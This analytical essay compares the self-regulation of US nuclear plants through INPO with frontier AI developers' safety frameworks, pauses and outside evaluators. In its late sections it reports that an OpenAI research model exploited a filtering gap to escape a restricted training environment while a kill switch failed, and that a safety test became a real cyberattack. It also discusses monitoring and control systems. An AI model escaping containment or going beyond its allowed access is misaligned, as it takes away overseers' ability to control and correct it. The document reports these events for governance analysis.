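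Rees calls the resulting system "communitarian regulation", in which a shared industrial morality and peer pressure keep companies in line. Peer pressure did not reduce pollution among chemical companies, which also shared a reputation, but INPO had other means of influencing its members.

### From the plant visit to the regulator

The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. The chapter *Changing Business as Usual* in its 2011 report describes how INPO oversaw 26 utilities, which ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

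Every two years, a team of about 20 inspectors studied each site's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks there. A third were permanent INPO staff, and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest joined for that visit alone, from utilities other than the one under inspection. The team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, training and how staff dealt with mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to treat safety as a matter of ticking boxes. Inspectors on loan also took useful ideas back to their own plants.

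INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, 40–50% got a 2, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. By 2011, a 5 was supposed to trigger a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

At an annual conference, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. Any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and other utilities could offer to lend the plant staff. At a larger dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1, an honour that one former executive compared to an Academy Award. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that when INPO's head calls, "you call him back immediately".

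A bad grade also cost money. Utilities insure their plants against damage and lost production through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The insurer could view the grades at INPO's office, and it charged lower premiums to the sites with the best grades. It also required customers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and none had ever tried the alternative. *Changing Business as Usual* gives no figure for the discount, so the risk of losing cover may have mattered more than the price.

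If managers still did not respond, INPO could take its complaint to the utility's board of directors. It could also go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can close a plant. The oil spill commission reports that INPO met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants. INPO may have told the regulator less than that suggests. INPO's current chief executive, Robert Willard, said at a conference in March 2026 that "we weren't very transparent with our regulator 13 years ago" (NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026)).

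### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of the system came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. Zack Pate, then INPO's president, recounted the history in a confidential letter to a committee of the utility's board. The utility's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" in December 1984 and told the chief executive. They returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a grade of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", then wrote again because the managers had been so defensive. In April 1986, after operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction, Pate met privately with the two top executives. INPO inspected again that October, found some improvement and raised the grade from 5 to 4. By then the NRC was also pressing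 the company, and the NRC's chairman met privately with the chief executive in November.

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant to shut down. According to the NRC's own account in Stello (1988), *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, it had received information that month about operators sleeping on duty and leaving the control room area unattended. It issued the order after investigators confirmed the information. The oil spill commission instead attributes the order to INPO's concerns, but the plant had kept operating for more than a year after INPO gave it the lowest grade. Private pressure from INPO had not fixed the plant in 27 months, and the NRC had done little better.

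INPO had more influence after the shutdown. At the chief executive's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The utility then sent its recovery plan to the NRC without properly consulting the panel. In August, Pate told the board's committee that the company's basic approach to running its reactors "has not changed". INPO gave the plant another 5 in September. When inspectors presented their findings in October, the chief executive asked why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

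The utility also resisted showing INPO the results of its own investigation. Pate insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to know the facts, and in December the company let one INPO manager read the papers. Witnesses had described one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep and others when operators played video games or had rubber-band fights.

Pate's letter went to the board's committee on 11 January 1988. Austin resigned on 3 February, and the chairman and chief executive, Lee Everett, retired in April. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, by TMI-Alert, a campaign group critical of the industry, attributes both departures to INPO's criticism. The oil spill commission also credits INPO and says the industry learned from the case that INPO had "a great deal of clout".

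That clout came partly from the regulator. TMI-Alert reports that the utility was paying an extra $5 million a month for replacement electricity, and that by August 1988 the shutdown had cost it more than $90 million. That was over 70 times the $1.25 million fine the NRC proposed. As long as the NRC kept the plant closed, the board had a strong financial reason to heed advice on how to reopen it.

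Federal authority, costly penalties and public embarrassment were all present at Peach Bottom, and executives elsewhere could see what had happened there. Claims Journal reported in 2010 that INPO did not owe its success to any of the three, but peer pressure may work quietly most of the time because everyone knows they can follow it.

### How much of the improvement was INPO's?

US nuclear plants have improved greatly since Three Mile Island. Reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident, and more than 90% of the time in the three years before 2010. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, emergency shutdowns also became much rarer, and the collective radiation accident rate fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. Performance has stayed strong, and the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its highest category for 2025 (Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*).

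INPO's share of the credit is hard to establish. Plants adopted better control rooms and training over the same decades, and operators gained experience. Government scrutiny also seems to have mattered. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors that spent 1% longer under review for an operating licence later had about 0.4% fewer reportable safety events a month. The result holds under many statistical controls but is still a correlation.

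Every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they could for chemical firms and Responsible Care. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes a 1998 MIT study that instead modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Those findings depend on the model's assumptions about what plants would have done without INPO.

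Running time is also an imperfect measure of safety, because owners want their plants to run whether or not anyone inspects them. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. INPO's standards therefore often helped utilities make money, which would have made the standards easier to enforce.

Some nuclear operators also burn coal, which allows a rough comparison. Morris told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear reactors, but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. According to the oil spill commission, electric utilities opposed government rules on toxic coal ash and relied instead on a voluntary plan for managing it. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Executives would probably have paid less attention to coal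 ash in any case, because it is less frightening than a meltdown. Still, the failure suggests that utilities were not unusually careful by nature.

### Did competition make plants less safe?

When the utilities founded INPO, most were regional monopolies. A plant in Georgia lost no customers by helping one in Illinois run better. INPO may have worked only because its members were not really rivals.

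Deregulation provided a partial test. Around the turn of the century, about half of US reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity in competitive wholesale markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at those reactors with changes at the others over the same period. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes trends common to both groups.

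Safety was at least as good under the new owners as under the old ones. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reports fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers than at reactors that stayed with utilities. Initiating events, which are unplanned changes in power that signal a malfunction, also became less common. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had earlier found that output at the same reactors rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Some of the rise in running time that executives credit to INPO may therefore be due to deregulation.

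Hausman's explanation is that the new owners had more to lose from a shutdown. A reactor costs much less to run than the coal and gas plants it competes with, so its owner earned large profits every day it operated. A regulated utility could usually recover its costs from customers, so it had less incentive to prevent outages.

*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) challenges the finding that safety improved. After correcting data and method problems in this line of research, it finds a much smaller effect on initiating events, and the effect is not statistically significant without the data from 2008 and 2009. The evidence that competition did no detectable harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made plants safer.

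Even the weaker claim applies only to an industry that already had strong oversight. Both groups of reactors belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC, so the studies cannot show whether fierce rivals would have created such a system. Hausman adds that the result might not hold if safety regulation became less strict, or at a plant close to permanent closure, whose owner has few future profits to protect. The study also could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly.

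Competition in wholesale electricity is also mild. Generators sell an identical product, and none can capture the market by switching on a new reactor a month before a rival.

### What peers missed

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water. Both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant during the years the damage developed, and the NRC had let the owner postpone a check of the lid by several weeks. Other utilities had strong reasons to want the lid repaired, but they could not insist on it because nobody knew about the damage.

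Operators outside the US have a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), formed after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Tokyo Electric Power was a member when a tsunami about 14 metres high struck its Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, causing three reactors to melt down. The company had received calculations in 2008 showing that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but had not raised the plant's defences. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry later blamed the accident on collusion between the company, the government and the regulators.

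Japanese operators were as vulnerable to one another's accidents as American ones. Fourteen months after the tsunami, every reactor in the country was out of service. This shared risk had not been enough to make the operators police one another effectively, and the regulator did not make up for it.

A shared reputation also motivates companies only if they recognise that a distant accident concerns them. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, people in other countries commonly respond to a nuclear accident by saying "we don't build our reactors that way". Since Fukushima, the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute has coordinated self-regulation in Japan, a role INPO describes on its page *Our Partners*.

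INPO removes a plant's name before sharing its lessons with other plants, which makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes. But INPO also keeps plants' grades secret, so people who live near a plant cannot find out its grade, and outside researchers cannot readily check whether bad grades predict trouble. TMI-Alert reports that Pennsylvania's governor struggled for months to get information about Peach Bottom, then ordered Philadelphia Electric and INPO to release their files. The utility appealed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has faulted some of INPO's inspections as too trusting and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

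### Start-ups and a smaller regulator

INPO now monitors plants' data all year, instead of relying mainly on a visit every two years, and sorts the stations into four categories. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, Place told Gallier (2026) that just under 70% of stations are in the category that needs the least attention and that INPO wants 90% there by 2030.

The industry's good record has become an argument for inspecting it less. In March 2026, the NRC approved changes that, together with other recent ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38% (NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*). Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the reduction for security inspections at 50%. At a conference that month, NRC chairman Ho Nieh cited the plants' performance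 and INPO's work as reasons for confidence in the changes.

This is risky if INPO draws part of its strength from the regulator. At Peach Bottom, information given to the NRC led to the shutdown that gave INPO its leverage over the board. A regulator with fewer inspectors may take longer to notice when a utility ignores its peers. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* also records a concern from a February 2026 roundtable that recent developments had challenged the NRC's independence. One suggestion there was that INPO could publicly support a strong regulator.

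New companies are entering the industry. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot program for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's program for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Between June and November, five reactor designs achieved a sustained nuclear reaction (POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026)).

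The start-ups resemble AI developers more than the old utilities do. They have different designs, compete for investors and want to protect their intellectual property. Place told Gallier that INPO was drawing up confidentiality agreements so that some start-ups would talk to it. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers will question anything that does not contribute directly to profit, and that they have not yet seen how INPO's methods improve reliability.

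An accident at a start-up's reactor would still hurt the rest of the industry, so INPO is trying to recruit start-ups. By April, 11 reactor vendors had joined its supplier program, seven more companies had signed confidentiality agreements with it, and another five were in early talks. More may join, since most of the developers are years away from selling electricity. Insurers consult INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. New companies that seek a licence through the NRC's established routes must also meet its training rule, and INPO already accredits the training programs of existing plants. So far, though, the companies with the most secrets and the least experience in the industry have been the slowest to accept oversight from their peers.

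### How far the comparison reaches

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power. They use these lessons to make five recommendations for AI industry groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two for national regulators. They argue that voluntary safety programs can be useful in AI because such programs draw on companies' expertise and resources.

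The history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) supports the argument that an industry body can hire experts more easily than a government can. Governments struggle to match the salaries of people who understand frontier models, as they did with nuclear engineers. INPO solved this problem by paying industry wages and borrowing staff from its members. A similar body for AI would also have fewer companies to oversee than the 26 nuclear utilities.

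However, the conditions that made those utilities willing to enforce standards are mostly missing among AI developers. Ellis subtitled his talk "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?" and named several differences between nuclear power and other industries, which are listed in the first four rows below.

| Condition | US nuclear utilities | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| A shared crisis | Three Mile Island | No single accident that has united the industry |
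| Competition | Little at first | Intense, for customers, staff and the lead in capability |
| Technology | Nearly identical from plant to plant | Broadly similar models, but new ones every few months |
| Secrets | Few | Training methods and unreleased models |
| Regulator | Can close an unsafe plant | No federal licensing body, though the government has restricted some models |

Secrecy is probably the hardest obstacle, because INPO's method depends on letting people from other companies look at everything. A visiting nuclear engineer might learn a better way to maintain pumps without harming the host, but an OpenAI researcher who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic could learn how to catch up with it. AI developers can avoid this problem by admitting evaluators from independent organisations, as Anthropic has done with METR. But those evaluators do not go back to run a rival's safety team,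 so good practices would spread less easily. A chief executive may also care less about their opinion than about the opinions of other chief executives.

Oil companies raised similar objections when the Deepwater Horizon commission proposed an INPO for offshore drilling. They worked in more varied conditions, feared disclosing proprietary information and wanted assurance that cooperation on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. The commission still recommended a safety institute, but insisted that it be separate from the American Petroleum Institute because the latter lobbied for the industry and had a record of opposing stricter rules.

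Nuclear operators also had a stronger financial incentive for safety than AI developers do, because preventing breakdowns raised their profits. Some AI precautions pay for themselves too, but others, such as strict filters on biological content, can reduce sales. Companies losing sales to the same precaution may prefer to relax it together rather than punish the first one to drop it.

The utilities founded INPO only after Three Mile Island, and operators worldwide founded WANO only after Chernobyl. Neither precedent shows that companies can build such organizations before a disaster prompts them to, and AI developers would have to do so while competing much harder than the utilities did.

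## How AI developers have changed their commitments in response to rivals

AI developers have not had an accident like Three Mile Island, and no institute inspects them, so their standards depend mostly on what each company chooses to promise. Since 2023, companies have weakened some written commitments, citing their rivals, but they have also published more, given outsiders access and, in 2026, held back some of their own training. OpenAI held back training mainly because of accidents with its own models, rather than because a rival had set a good example.

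### Frameworks spread while governments asked for them

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and the dates of the next two are consistent with the idea that rivals copied it. OpenAI (2025) dates its Preparedness Framework to December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. Anthropic describes both as arriving "within a few months", although Google DeepMind's came eight months after Anthropic's.

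Governments also wanted companies to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI gave that date in an update on promises it had made at the AI summits in Bletchley and Seoul. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A company that published one between the two summits may have been keeping its promise to governments rather than responding to Anthropic.

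Legal duties came later. In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). It kept its older framework, partly for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic's example therefore plausibly prompted the first two frameworks but is a weaker explanation for later ones.

Publishing a framework is also cheap. It takes some staff time and delays nothing until a model reaches one of the danger thresholds.

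### Exceptions for careless rivals

Developers soon added exceptions to their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Since October 2024, however, a note in the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower those safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the existing danger. If it lowered its safeguards, the company promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

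Google DeepMind added a similar reservation when it revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* in February 2025. The company recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that it might not adopt them itself unless others did.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* to let it adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a system with a "High" or "Critical" level of a dangerous capability without comparable safeguards. The framework normally requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing a model at the High level, and to have safeguards during development as well at the Critical level. Before adjusting these requirements, OpenAI must confirm that a rival has released such a system and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the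 rival's.

Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous biological requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop only 50%. OpenAI might argue that lowering its own figure to 70% adds little danger, because a terrorist could already use the rival's model. A third company with the same clause could make the same argument, and the least careful developer would then have lowered the standard for everyone. The requirement to announce the change is the best protection against this, because the public would at least know that safeguards had been weakened.

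All three companies adopted such clauses within about six months. If the order of events suggests that companies copied each other's frameworks, it also suggests that they copied these exceptions, although each could have seen the same difficulty independently.

Other revisions loosened a standard without reference to rivals. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its main evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality. It had also just found that its latest evaluations were three days late under the old rule. In May 2025, the company narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic said the relevant threats did not warrant that protection, but it made the change in the same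 month that it first put the standard into effect. Such changes may be sensible corrections or the gradual drift that Barkett and colleagues describe, and either can happen without competition.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The largest weakening of commitments came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from stronger ones that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

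Its main argument concerns collective action. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so one company's precautions may not reduce it much. If a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful ones determine the pace of development. The careful developer also loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. A pause by one company could therefore leave the world less safe.

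Anthropic lowered a commitment because rivals might act carelessly in future, a situation it concedes "has not yet arisen". This still counts as a race to the bottom, because fear of what rivals may do can be enough to make a developer lower its standards.

Another reason the company gave was that its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials produced ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models had appeared. The company also said that governments had moved slowly and that Washington had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety.

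Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its own future requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that the strictest level of security for a model, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. That obstacle would exist even without competitors, but a company with no rivals could wait until it had solved the problem, so rivalry helps to explain why Anthropic gave up the promise instead.

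The strongest defence of the change came months later, in a discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. One commenter supposed, for illustration, that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% if another company does. Stopping alone would then be the worse choice, even for people who think the danger is terrible.

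That calculation assumes that rivals would not slow down if Anthropic paused. In the models by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and by Gan, one developer's caution slows its rivals at least partly. If a pause by Anthropic raised its rivals' chance of success from 60% to 85%, pausing would be the better choice.

The calculation also depends on Anthropic being right that it is the safer company. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if all of them do, none will pause. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards inadequate, so he has little reason to accept the 80%.

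Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, strengthening it in some ways and weakening it in others. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. It also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing when it had removed material from a public risk report. The same revision limited access to the unredacted reports to a group of at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read them. Anthropic said it restricted access because the material was sensitive and the company had grown.

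### What the competitor clauses require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains three promises that depend on rivals. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
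| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay anything |

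Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are each three months away from a highly capable model. If both competitors can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic must match them. If only one can, the second promise does not apply, and neither does the first, because Anthropic has no lead. Anthropic has said only that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases that the promises do not cover. The race models predict the most pressure to cut corners when the race is close and a rival is careless.

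The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier pace. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automated research is largely responsible and that the trend will lead to further acceleration. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, when it clarified that steady progress does not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

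In November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic may therefore not yet have a highly capable model, but the first promise also covers a model it is about to develop.

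Even so, the declaration has probably triggered neither promise to delay. The first requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, and Amodei wrote that month that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The second requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, which Anthropic has not claimed to have.

Regardless of what its rivals do, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model if it has cut so much from the public version that readers cannot judge the report's conclusions. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see almost everything the company removed.

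Outsiders would struggle to check whether the promises apply. The policy does not require Anthropic to announce which situation it thinks it is in, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to know. There are a few partial checks:

- Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it relies on rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead despite a high level of risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report.
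- A third party reviews the company's compliance about once a year, but only with its main procedures. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had completed its paperwork without judging whether it was really in the lead.
- OpenAI and Anthropic have both published measures of how well their models predict text. These could indicate who is ahead if the companies use comparable tests, but they cannot reveal what a rival will finish next month.

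METR may be best placed to compare the two companies, because it now has staff inside or agreements with both. But each company can redact what METR publishes, and competitors would most want to read that comparison.

### OpenAI pauses after its own accidents

OpenAI weakened its written policy in 2025, but it acted more cautiously in the summer of 2026. In July, one of its safety tests turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI also found early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking.

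On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was shifting resources towards safety.

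OpenAI's rules for the Critical level required safeguards during development, and the company slowed development when it thought a model might be approaching that level. This is some of the best evidence that a voluntary framework can affect conduct. But an attack on another company's systems was also embarrassing and could have led to a lawsuit, so OpenAI had reasons beyond the framework to fix the problem.

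OpenAI was not obviously following a rival's example when it paused frontier model training for two weeks, and its competitive position gave it reasons to hurry. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says investors were disappointed that the company was growing more slowly than Anthropic. OpenAI's revenue had risen 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic had reported more than $11.5 billion. The decision to pause under these conditions suggests that OpenAI does not always yield to competitive pressure.

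Some people suspected that the developer had not really chosen to pause. 刘 reports that critics worried "paused for safety" could become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a failed run.

By September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was considering a broader pause. At a staff meeting, he raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company in that position may give up less by pausing, because it can use some of the computing power this frees to serve customers.

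On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering of web-address lookups and escaped from a restricted training environment. OpenAI's kill switch failed, and the company paused training of its most powerful models (TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). Altman had discussed a pause that rivals would join earlier that month, but after the escape OpenAI paused without waiting for them.

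OpenAI also changed its routine procedures. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the debate about slowing down, it held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet safety requirements. In November, it described a central control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. If that system fails, research on frontier models stops too. That looks like a direct response to the September failure.

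### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are a clearer case of one company following another. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September 2026. Anthropic announced its terms in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI announced its own about a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff; other evaluators on narrower terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
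| What they can see | For METR, much the same as an employee | What falls within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Control over publication | No veto over METR's reports; other evaluators have more limited rights to publish | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay |
| Redactions | Narrow ones | Confidential information |

Anthropic gives one organisation unusually broad access, which Anthropic compares to the access of examiners who work inside a bank. OpenAI works with more organisations but agrees in advance on what each will examine. A fixed scope could prevent an assessor from following a problem into another part of the company. The right to request a delay also matters, because a warning that appears after a model's release can't influence the decision to release it.

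The order of events supports the view that competition can raise standards. But OpenAI may also have been following the White House accord, or responding to several months of public trouble with its models. Both companies chose METR, but this is weak evidence of copying because few organisations can do this work.

Giving evaluators access is riskier for a company than publishing a framework, because it exposes trade secrets and invites criticism the company cannot fully control. But it need not slow development, so a developer can accept evaluators and still race its rivals.

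### Two announcements on one day

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary and that Amodei denied any security incident had prompted it.

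Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. The company can still use the model at once for safety research or cyber defence if it has found the model safe. The wait is meant to keep a new model from helping to build its successor before people have studied it. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, according to InfoQ.

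Anthropic also made less visible changes. InfoQ reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and planned to move more than 100 others. It had postponed the release of some new models until it improved its filters against misuse, and had restricted one model's use inside the company. Important new algorithms must now pass a safety review before Anthropic uses them in training.

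These steps went beyond what the competitor clauses seem to have required. In November, Anthropic delayed training on its own, even though in February it had dropped its promise to pause alone. Anyone judging the company only by its written policy would have missed this, but a voluntary delay is also easier to abandon than a promised one.

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles for the whole industry:

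- AI developers should limit how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.
- Before passing each capability threshold, a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards.

Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The principles therefore require nothing specific of OpenAI or anyone else for now.

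One proposal is for companies to share a limit on capability, measured by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. InfoQ reports that scores published by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, on a logarithmic scale, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. The shared limit might be 0.7, for example, until monitoring methods improved. Companies would have to test their models on the same text, and later training could still make a model more dangerous in ways its perplexity score did not reflect.

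OpenAI's announcement came soon after Anthropic's, but its substance was older. OpenAI had published its new procedures for managing risk on 18 November and Pachocki's proposal on 22 November, and Altman had called for shared standards at the United Nations in September. Rivalry may therefore have influenced the date of OpenAI's announcement more than its content.

OpenAI may also have influenced Anthropic. InfoQ reports that Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI had begun assessing the risks of internal training and deployment that summer. He now wants the law to require such assessments of every frontier developer. His acknowledgment is better evidence that Anthropic noticed OpenAI's practice than the order of events alone, but it does not establish that OpenAI's example caused Anthropic to change its own practice.

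The two companies also agree that they will not take some precautions alone. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful developers do not fall behind. Amodei wants the law to impose the stronger limits, because a single company that abandons them could endanger the public. Anthropic used this reasoning in February to withdraw its pledge. The reasoning supports collective rules, but it also gives each company a reason to postpone the most expensive precautions until everyone else accepts them.

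Many online commenters saw the announcements as self-serving. InfoQ quotes some who accused Anthropic of taking the lead and then asking the government to stop others from catching up. A leading developer does benefit if everyone slows down while it is ahead, which is a reason to examine the rules it proposes. But that benefit cannot explain a delay that applies only to Anthropic.

### What the delays cost

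The weight these steps deserve depends partly on what the companies gave up to take them, because a company that only wanted to look safe would prefer steps that require little sacrifice and are easy to announce. What the companies are known to have given up varies widely.

| Step | What the company held back | What is known about the cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of training on models for release; its largest planned run for longer | Altman expected later releases to be affected |
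| OpenAI's September pause | Training and testing of its most capable models | OpenAI calls it "a real competitive cost" but gives no figure |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Amodei calls it "very substantial" |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in capability research, for 14 days | Probably small |
| OpenAI's two principles | Nothing yet | None |

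Almost all the evidence comes from the companies, which want credit for their sacrifices. Despite the August pause, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. OpenAI earned less than Anthropic in the second quarter, but that was before the pause, so the pause cannot have caused the gap. Any loss from the pause would have come later, from delayed models.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI does not plan to pass this cost directly to customers, so it will reduce the company's margins. Unlike the cost of a two-week pause, this cost will continue for as long as the monitoring does.

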